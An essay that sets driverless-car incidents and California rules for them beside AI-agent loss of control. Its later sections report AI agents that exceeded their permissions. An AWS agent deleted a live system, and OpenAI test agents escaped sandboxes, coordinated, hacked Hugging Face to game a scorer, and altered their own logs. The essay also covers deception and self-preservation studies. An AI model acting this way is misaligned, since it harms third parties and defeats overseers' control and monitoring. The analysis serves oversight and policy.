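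In the middle of the month, an empty Waymo in San Diego backed through the crossing gates of a trolley line at the County Center–Little Italy station, KPBS's *Push for local control of driverless vehicles continues* reported. The transit agency was still investigating. TechRadar's *Waymo pulls driverless taxis from all US highways* reported that the car had become stuck on the tracks and reversed through the barrier to avoid a train. If so, reversing was the right response, because breaking a barrier does far less harm than colliding with a train. The fault would lie in whatever had put the car on the tracks. A rule requiring the car to stay where it was whenever its software could not interpret the situation would have made things worse.

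### What police and firefighters can do

Emergency crews meet driverless cars that are in the way and have nobody inside to shout at. Early on 1 March 2026, after a shooting in Austin that killed three people, a Waymo blocked an ambulance on its way to the scene. The ambulance had to take another route, and a police officer got into the car and drove it into a garage. Within the next half-hour or so, firefighters reported up to five more Waymos blocking the emergency corridor nearby. (Centrum.cz, which gives this account, draws on American reports.)

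California has since set minimum standards for such encounters. Since 1 July 2026, companies seeking a permit for driverless cars have had to certify that staff who know the car's situation will answer within 30 seconds, both on an emergency telephone line and on a voice link that officers can use beside the car. Those staff must be able to immobilise the car, let an officer move it, or move it as the officer directs. Companies must also publish instructions for emergency crews, including how to tell whether the car is driving itself, how to turn off self-driving, and how to find out whether passengers are inside.

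An officer can move the car directly only if it has an override. California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires an override to work for police and firefighters "if the autonomous vehicle is equipped" with one. Without it, they depend on the person at the other end of the voice link. Thirty seconds is quick for a call centre, but an ambulance travelling at 50 km/h covers more than 400 metres in that time.

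The voice link is also of little use while the car is moving. On 6 November 2026 the California Highway Patrol was holding back traffic on Interstate 280 in San Francisco so that somebody could clear debris. A Waymo drove past the stopped traffic and tried to get round the patrol cars. It stayed back only after several officers blocked it with their vehicles, as police near Glasgow had done with a runaway electric car. The Highway Patrol said it had no communication with the company about the incident.

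### What the crash figures show

The incidents above are alarming, but they come from a very large number of journeys. Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a person at the wheel by the time of the freeway order, according to TechRadar. In Los Angeles alone, the company reported 67 million miles without a crash that caused a serious or fatal injury, and estimated that human drivers would have had 11 such crashes over the same distance. The Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026) compares the company's Los Angeles figures with federal crash data.

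If Waymo's cars were as likely as human drivers to have such crashes, the probability of seeing none when 11 were expected would be e⁻¹¹, or about one in 60,000. Chance alone therefore cannot explain the gap. With no crashes observed, the 95% upper confidence limit on the expected number is about three, or 27% of 11. The advantage is large, provided that 11 is the right number to compare with.

The newspaper's own review casts doubt on Waymo's count of zero serious-injury crashes. It found that fewer than 1% of the 186 Waymo crashes reported in Los Angeles County in 2026 caused a suspected serious injury, which implies one such crash. Waymo's data may stop earlier in the year, or the company may define serious injury more narrowly. Counting one crash instead of none raises the highest plausible rate from 27% to about 43% of the human rate, which would still be a considerable improvement.

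The expected figure of 11 is harder to check than the arithmetic, because it depends on an estimate of how often people crash on the same kinds of road, at the same hours and in the same weather. Matthew Raifman, who compiles crash data at the University of California, Berkeley, thinks driverless cars are "likely quite safer" than people in most conditions, but only in the places where they may operate today. Sceptics add that companies have an incentive to under-report crashes or classify them as less serious. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an outside body, also found a lower crash rate in July 2026, by 68% per mile, according to Centrum.cz. Waymo claims larger reductions, of 82% in injury-causing crashes and 95% in serious ones, but the institute counted a different set of crashes.

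Raw crash totals are a worse guide to safety than crash rates, and can mislead in either direction. Waymo's crashes in Los Angeles County rose from 69 in 2024 to 219 in 2025 because the company put more cars on the road. Its rate fell from about 57 crashes per million miles in 2023 to fewer than six in 2026. Waymo was involved in 536 of the 572 driverless-car crashes reported in California by 19 November, according to Land Line's *California to Waymo* (2026), but that share means little without the miles each company drove. The reports also include many minor knocks that human drivers would never report. Of the 186 crashes in the county in 2026, 82 happened while the Waymo was standing still.

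Waymo has driven too few miles for anyone to compare its death rate confidently with that of human drivers. Americans suffer a little over one road death per 100 million miles, so about three would be expected over Waymo's total mileage, and anything from one to five would be unremarkable. The Los Angeles Times describes three fatal crashes involving a Waymo, and the Waymo did not appear to be at fault in any of them.

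### Average safety and control

A low crash rate does not show that the company can stop its cars when they misbehave. A perfectly reliable vehicle that no one could stop would injure nobody, but its operator would have no control over it. Full control of the vehicles does not guarantee safety either, since a bus company with sound brakes and reckless drivers can still injure many people.

Supporters of driverless cars argue that the average harm to people on the road should count for most. An injured pedestrian is no better off because somebody could have sent the car a command in time. Taking the cars off the road would also put many of their passengers into cars with human drivers, who break the same rules. In Austin, five other vehicles passed the same school bus, some of them before the Waymo did.

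By a rough estimate, human drivers covering two million miles a week would have about 17 serious crashes a year at the rate Waymo assumes for Los Angeles. Even at the least favourable of the rates above, 43% of the human rate, the fleet would have about seven. A shared software fault would have to cause about ten extra serious crashes a year to cancel that advantage. The recorded school bus passings and freeway incursions caused no serious crashes.

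Those who would put control first reply that an average covers only past miles, on roads the company chose and with software it may since have replaced. Seven cars drove into the same closure on one day in May. If workers had been in those lanes, the ten extra crashes might have happened in one night. The average also doesn't show who bears the risk. A car may spare its passenger a collision at a junction but endanger a road worker who never chose to ride in it. Finally, a company that cannot detect or interrupt its cars' errors learns about its faults from bystanders' videos, as Waymo and the regulators partly did.

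Both arguments are sound, but they apply to different decisions. The crash record is the better basis for deciding whether a fleet should be on city streets at all, and there it favours Waymo. It is much weaker evidence about a new type of road. Waymo had offered freeway rides for only about a year, with a break of some two months, so most of its 271.3 million miles came from slower streets. When a company has issued a correction for a known fault and the fault has come back, the ability to stop it should weigh more than the average crash rate, because the evidence behind that average did not prevent the repeat.

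### What a state can order

On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo from operating or testing driverless cars on the state's freeways but let its service on other streets continue. The order, which became public on 17 November, cited an "imminent hazard" from repeated incursions into construction zones, according to The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*. Waymo said the encounters on Route 101 had caused no injuries or collisions, but it also withdrew from freeways in other states. It kept testing there with specialists at the wheel, who face the same problem of staying attentive as Uber's test driver did in Tempe.

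The lack of injuries did not weaken the legal basis for the order. The state defines an imminent hazard as a condition with a substantial likelihood of severe injury before an investigation could finish, so the DMV can act before anyone is hurt or the cause is known. New rules in April 2026 gave it more precise options than suspending a whole permit. It may limit a fleet's size, area or hours, restrict the types of road or weather in which it operates, or require a test driver in the car. The same rules set time limits for companies and for the state.

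| Event | Time limit in California |
|---|---|
| An emergency official calls the company or uses the car's voice link | Staff must respond within 30 seconds |
| An emergency official orders an area cleared | The company must direct its fleet to leave or avoid it within 2 minutes |
| A police officer issues a notice of noncompliance | The company must pass it to the DMV within 72 hours |
| The DMV restricts or suspends a permit by the ordinary route | 30 days' written notice |
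| The DMV finds an imminent hazard | Immediate effect; the company has 5 days to request a hearing, which must follow within 21 days |

Waymo can request a hearing, but the freeway order stays in force meanwhile. It ends when the DMV is satisfied that the company has corrected the deficiencies, and the rules set no date for that.

The rule gives a company two minutes to instruct its cars to leave an emergency zone, but it does not measure when the last car has gone, which is what matters to firefighters. A company could therefore meet the deadline while one of its cars stood stalled in front of a fire engine, although it might still face restrictions on its permit afterwards. KTVU's *Autonomous vehicles will start getting traffic tickets on California streets* described the two minutes as the time for clearing cars from the zone. In its *Final Statement of Reasons*, the DMV explains that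 it changed the definition to match state law after companies and others objected to an earlier wording that went beyond it. The department's own announcement, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), nevertheless describes a duty for every car inside the area to leave.

A notice of noncompliance replaces the driver's traffic ticket, but it goes to the company and carries no fine. Under the statute (FindLaw, *California Code, Vehicle Code*), the notice does not create a presumption that the car is unsafe, and the company may contest it. KTVU reported that in serious cases marked for priority review, the company has only 24 hours to give the DMV the details. Koopman told ABC7 News for *Driverless cars can now get citations* that a fine of several hundred dollars means little to a large company, and that keeping a count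 of violations might be enough to change its behaviour. That depends on the DMV using the count. Twenty notices about school buses from one city would point to a shared fault sooner than twenty separate fines, but only if somebody reads them together and has the power to act, which the DMV now has.

Texas makes the owner of the car, or the holder of its operating authorisation, liable for traffic offences while the automated system is driving, and the state can suspend or withdraw that authorisation. Cities have much less say. In California, the DMV and the Public Utilities Commission have full authority over driverless cars, so San Diego cannot refuse them or adjust their service, even around its trolley lines. In 2026, its city council voted to ask the state for that authority.

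## Applying the same test to AI agents

California could order Waymo off its freeways because freeways have fixed locations and the company knows where its cars are. An AI agent is harder to confine. It is a program that uses an AI model to work towards a goal, choosing its own steps and carrying them out with software tools such as a web browser or a command line (a window for typing instructions to a computer). Like a driverless taxi, it runs a control loop, in which it reads a file or web page, chooses an action, reads the result and chooses again. After a single instruction to compare broadband prices, an agent may take fifty actions before it reports back.

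### Permissions as operating limits

An agent's operating limits are mostly permissions, the settings that determine what it may read, change or run. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, distinguish permissions from affordances, the opportunities an agent's surroundings offer it. For example, an e-mail account is an affordance, while authorisation to read its messages but not send any is a permission.

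They recommend an old rule of computer security called least privilege, under which a program gets only the access its task requires. They also advise developers to ask whether the task needs a given affordance and to consider every action it would make possible. Considering every action is easy for a calendar but close to impossible for a command line, through which an agent can do almost anything the computer can.

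*Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which an AI agent's permissions were too wide for its task. In December 2025, a coding agent from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, had a routine bug to fix. It deleted and rebuilt the production environment, the live system that customers use, causing a 13-hour outage. Bollinger and colleagues say the system was working as designed. That is true in the same sense as at Warsaw, because the agent pursued its task in a way that defeated the purpose. It could not have deleted the live system without permission to do so.

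Developers can limit an AI agent with an instruction, such as "do not use the internet", which works only if the agent follows it. They can also set up a barrier by disconnecting the network, which stops the agent even if it ignores the instruction, as long as the barrier has no gap.

### Rival definitions

Barrett and colleagues quote two leading definitions of loss of control for AI. The definition in the International AI Safety Report, a review of research by a large group of experts, requires that AI systems operate outside anyone's control, "with no clear path to regaining control". The EU's Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI, which accompanies the AI Act, describes the risk of people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model".

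As Stix and colleagues point out, the two definitions differ on whether lost control can be regained. Suppose a company cannot shut down a model on Monday but manages it on Tuesday, using a method its engineers already had in mind. Monday's failure would probably count as a loss of control under the Code, but it would not under the Report. Neither definition includes how much time the operator has before harm occurs, which decided most of the vehicle cases.

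A bill by the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal is much broader. Its list includes any AI system that "operates beyond the scope intended by human designers or operators". Read literally, that wording covers both the AWS agent and a spelling checker that wrongly changes a surname.

Stix and colleagues prefer grades to a single threshold. They place events on two scales: severity, which is how many people an event affects and how badly, and persistence, which is how hard it is to interrupt the harm. This gives three grades:

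- Deviation causes some harm or inconvenience but stays below the level of economic damage that the US government uses to identify national-level events.
- Bounded loss of control causes great damage and is difficult to contain, though people can contain it, perhaps at great cost.
- Strict loss of control is as severe and permanent as an event can be, such as human extinction.

The grades help a government decide which events deserve its attention. They are less useful to an investigator because they measure damage, not whether anyone could have prevented it. An agent that nobody could stop for an hour, but that happened to do little harm, would count as a deviation. The severity and persistence scales are also less separate than they look, because Stix and colleagues used economic impact as a stand-in for both when they plotted 12 scenarios from the literature. As a result, their chart can't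 show an event that is costly but brief.

The International AI Safety Report also separates active from passive loss of control. In the active kind, AI systems behave in ways that undermine human oversight. In the passive kind, people hand over decisions because they trust the system or fear falling behind competitors, until the decisions are too complex or opaque for anyone to check. Bollinger and colleagues heard about the early stages of passive loss of control in interviews with 14 specialists. As agents prove useful, their operators review the work less critically, lose track of what the agents have done, and end up giving away authority they never meant to transfer. In 1983, Bainbridge described much the same decline in plant operators.

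Disruption alone can make people lose control in the wide sense that Chin and colleagues use. Suppose residents start using agents to write planning objections, and a town council receives a hundred times as many as before. Its planning officials can no longer decide applications by the legal deadline. They have lost control of the planning office even though no agent runs it, and they could not regain control by switching off any one machine. Questions about an operator's commands are therefore of little use in cases like this.

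### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI wanted to measure how well its models could attack software. In the test, ExploitGym, each agent gets a program with a known weakness and must use that weakness to retrieve a hidden piece of data. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer without internet access, and was supposed to have no contact with the others. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and never intended to release.

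On 8 July agents began leaving messages for one another in an internal service that supplied them with software packages. They also used the service to reach the internet. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. The report is by two staff of METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety group.

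Between 11 and 13 July the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and gained administrator-level access to parts of its systems. They also downloaded four private code repositories and some internal data. They then turned to OpenAI's own network and gained administrator control of a group of research computers on 19 July.

The test itself explains much of the agents' behavior. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and some of those were probably impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on their message board were among these 198. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one.

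Many agents had already worked out the answers by cheating. They expected the scoring program to check the record of their work and reject any answer obtained by cheating, and METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check the record, so the intrusion could not have improved any agent's score.

The agents wrote out their reasoning as they worked, and investigators could read it afterwards. It shows that the agents often recognised the attack as beyond their task. One described it as "potentially outside intended scope" and continued. Another stopped because it had no authority to harm real infrastructure, but when a fellow agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, it treated this as authorisation and resumed. A few refused to take part, but of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four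 hours when the attack began, over 90% quickly joined.

### Who noticed, and when

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using a message board, and cases of forbidden internet access, during training |
| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to an ExploitGym run. On-call staff advise that it need not stop |
| 4–5 July | The agents' activity brings down the package service. Staff find that agents had gained administrator control of it, and take it offline |
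| 7 July | After repairs, cybersecurity tests resume |
| 8 July | Agents set up a new message board and reach the internet |
| 11 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 13 July | Hugging Face cuts off their access |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion |
| 19 July | An alert about the package service leads OpenAI to begin stopping ExploitGym runs |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents with the Hugging Face attack |
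| 23 July | OpenAI reports that it has shut down all work with this family of models |
| 29 July | OpenAI finds and shuts down one more version |

Hugging Face contained the attack in about two days without knowing who was behind it, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI's decisive alert came six days later. On 17 July, OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data.

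OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and said it should never have happened. Its technical report, published the same day, attributed the incident to "a rare and unexpected confluence of events": impossible tasks, persistent models and messages that drew agents away from their goals. "Rare" is hard to accept, since agents had already messaged each other and reached the internet in May. The July incident differed in the scale of the harm to another company. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) presents the same report as a record of warnings that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on.

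METR's account supports OpenAI's on the main facts, but it has limits. The three investigators spent six days on OpenAI's premises and had to rely on AI agents, which they described as often unreliable, to analyse about 1,300 very long transcripts. OpenAI set the dates they examined and could remove non-public information, although METR says nothing important to its conclusions is missing except where the report notes it. The NTSB, by contrast, sets the scope of its own investigations. The Decoder reported that in July, before publishing these findings, METR had called for broader inquiries that would also establish whether training reinforced the behaviour and whether the developer's remedies would work. METR's own inquiry covered neither question. One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the incident a major warning shot and said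 there might not be another.

### The verdict on OpenAI

OpenAI had an effective command, which was to stop the test runs. Its staff knew how to do that and had considered it on 27 June, two weeks before the first intrusion into Hugging Face. They had a second chance after the outage of 4 July. By the three questions used for the 737 MAX, not stopping the runs was an avoidable mistake by the operator, like Knight Capital's decision to keep its router connected. The agents' activity from 8 to 19 July also surprised OpenAI, but its own monitoring could have detected it sooner. As a safeguard, the company read the written reasoning of many models in training, but it did not do so in these tests. It estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in.

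Stopping the agents would not have stopped everything they had started. Some left programs running on Hugging Face's servers, and others set up devices that would send information to the message board after the agents had finished. OpenAI's staff had to remove 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created and rebuild a group of computers. Hugging Face could not command the agents and could only shut them out.

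The definitions give different answers for the same events:

| Test | Does the Hugging Face case qualify? |
|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report | No, because OpenAI had a clear way to end it |
| EU Code of Practice | Arguably, because the agents did not stay within their limits, although the shutdown worked |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Yes, because the agents operated beyond their intended scope |
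| Stix and colleagues' grades | A deviation, on the damage known so far |
| The three questions | No, an avoidable mistake by OpenAI |

OpenAI's own wording fits the first and last rows. It wrote that today's models make loss-of-control incidents possible, not that this had been one.

### The Australian Medicare portal

In September 2026 the Australian government revealed that an OpenAI agent had hacked the statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and accessed public and non-public files (Coker, 2026, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*). The agent was researching public spending on health at the time, according to Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI*, and was not taking part in a hacking test. The intrusion took place on 18 June, and OpenAI said it learned of it only in August. In its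 notice to the government, quoted in HotNews.ro's *Ironia OpenAI*, OpenAI said the agent had read parts of the portal's program files and settings and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had read patient records or deleted anything.

OpenAI could presumably have stopped the agent, but nobody there noticed in time. Whether anyone should have noticed depends on how long the intrusion lasted and what monitoring was in place, and OpenAI was still investigating when its executives testified in parliament. If the intrusion lasted only minutes and no automatic check covered it, this case was closer to a loss of control than the Hugging Face case, where staff had weeks of specific warnings.

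The delay in reporting the intrusion is easier to judge. OpenAI knew of it from early August, and its chief executive met Australia's deputy prime minister on 1 September. But the company did not notify the responsible agency until 10 September, 84 days after the intrusion, and then did so through an e-mail address that staff checked once a day. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's strategy chief, conceded that the response was not good enough. The agency could not know that the portal needed securing until the notice arrived.

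Companies currently decide whether to disclose such incidents. The Australian government has accepted a review's proposal to require immediate reports of AI misbehaviour and cyber incidents, and plans to legislate in 2027.

### What the experiments support

Laboratory studies have looked for tendencies in AI models that could make them hard to control. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) rated 19 of these studies in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*. They considered only active loss of control, in which a system seeks power or resists correction, and assessed eight properties that could contribute to it.

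| Property | What it means | Rating of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic deception | Misleading people to reach a goal | Weakly plausible |
| Reward hacking | Earning a high score in a way the developers did not intend | Weakly plausible |
| Agency | Pursuing complex goals with little help | Weakly plausible |
| Goal misgeneralisation | Pursuing the wrong goal when conditions differ from training | Weakly plausible |
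| Persuasion | Changing people's beliefs or actions | Weakly plausible |
| Self-preservation | Avoiding shutdown or modification | Weakly plausible |
| Autonomous replication | Copying itself to other computers without help | Speculative |
| Situational awareness | Recognising what it is and what situation it is in | Weakly implausible |

Three of the researchers rated every study separately and settled differences by majority vote. They asked whether each study measured the property it claimed to, whether it covered the whole of that property, and whether the result would hold outside the laboratory. "Weakly plausible" therefore describes the quality of the evidence, not the likelihood of the outcome.

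The evidence on deception is the broadest, with seven assessments. Several independent experiments found models pretending to share their developers' aims or secretly working against instructions. Uuk and colleagues trust behavioural tests like these more than tests that question a model about itself, because a model may have memorised the right answers in training. That problem makes the rating for situational awareness the least stable. Stricter scoring would change it to "highly implausible" and more generous scoring to "weakly plausible". Only two studies covered replication, and their results conflicted.

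No study scored highly on whether its result would hold outside the laboratory. Uuk and colleagues think this may be unavoidable for the most dangerous behaviour, since researchers can't responsibly let an agent try to copy itself across the real internet. The review chose studies partly for their influence, which biases it towards striking results. It is also biased in the other direction because it covers only models released up to mid-2025, a generation behind the newest.

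The Hugging Face case partly fills this gap for reward hacking. Agents tried to cheat a test by breaking into another company's live systems, which no laboratory study would have permitted. But this was a single incident, in which safeguards were reduced and the test included impossible tasks, so it cannot show how often agents behave this way in ordinary use.

### Bad settings and contrived tests

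A sceptic can explain most of this without assuming a loss of control. OpenAI asked its agents to attack software, left some of its safeguards off, and gave them tasks that no model had solved. It also gave them all the same login for a shared service, which they used to build their first message board without breaking into anything. With the instructions and surrounding software that OpenAI's customers get, the tendency to attack infrastructure in this test fell more than 100-fold. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and behaved with some caution. On this reading, the remedy is better settings, as it was for the AWS agent.

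The sceptic is right about the remedy but has not explained the behaviour. OpenAI did deny the agents internet access, and when it blocked the routes they had found, they had new ones within days. In many cases, the agents' written reasoning also shows that they knew about the limits. Bad settings made the attack possible, much as a loose floor mat can make a runaway car possible, but the operator still did not want what followed.

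The objection that the tests are contrived, which Uuk and colleagues largely accept, applies more to the laboratory studies than to the Medicare case, in which the agent had an ordinary research task. The Medicare evidence is limited in another way, because the public description of what the agent did comes mainly from OpenAI.

### What carries over from vehicles

Written limits, time budgets and independent stops all apply to agents. OpenAI now expects staff who receive a severe alert to pause the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. That would have been soon enough in the Hugging Face case, provided the alert came early, because the agents took nearly 13 hours to get from a single server to administrator-level access across several groups of servers. OpenAI eventually wants automatic systems to shut down the most serious cases, which follows Bainbridge's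 rule about failures that develop too quickly for a person to respond.

A stop is independent only if the agents cannot reach it or falsify the data it relies on. METR found that agents had altered the record of their own actions in about 7% of the transcripts it examined, always in small ways. OpenAI reports that no attempt it saw affected the logs that its scorers and monitors use. Both reports can be true if they describe different logs. But a monitor that depends on the agent's own record has the same flaw as the position alarm on the Royal Majesty. Cutting off the agents' computers or network from outside would be safer.

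### What does not carry over

Agents can be copied, which changes the arithmetic of rare events. If each of *n* agents has a chance *p* of finding a way out, the chance that at least one finds it is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If each of 10,000 agents has a one in 1,000 chance of breaking out, a breakout is almost certain. Reducing each agent's chance to one in 100,000 lowers the overall chance to about 10%, but a breakout becomes almost certain again if the company then runs a million agents. One success may be enough, because the agent that finds a way out can tell the others, as happened in July. Waymo cars share the same faults, but one car does not pass a new fault to the others mid-journey. Copying also makes it harder to confirm that every copy has stopped; OpenAI discovered another version of the model six days after the reported shutdown.

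Agents also act faster than people can follow. The messages on the board averaged about ten a minute, day and night, for five days. Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events from the attack, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). No supervisor could have read them as they happened, so people must rely on software to choose what they see. The time budget starts only when that software raises an alert.

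A car can leave its operating limits in only a few ways, most of which engineers can list, but an AI agent can look for ways that nobody listed. After the July outage, OpenAI blocked the weaknesses it had identified, but the agents found others in the same service. Agents may also follow orders from unexpected sources. The agent that had stopped its attack started again when another agent typed "GO". OpenAI is now training its models to distrust instructions from agents that have no authority to give them.

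Finally, an agent may behave differently in a test than in service. It might recognise the test and behave well only there, and the evidence on situational awareness is too weak to rule this out. In July, the prospect of a score instead drove the agents' worst behaviour, and their written reasoning was full of guesses about how the scorer worked. They also had weaker safeguards than customers get. Test results may therefore overstate or understate how safe an agent is in service.
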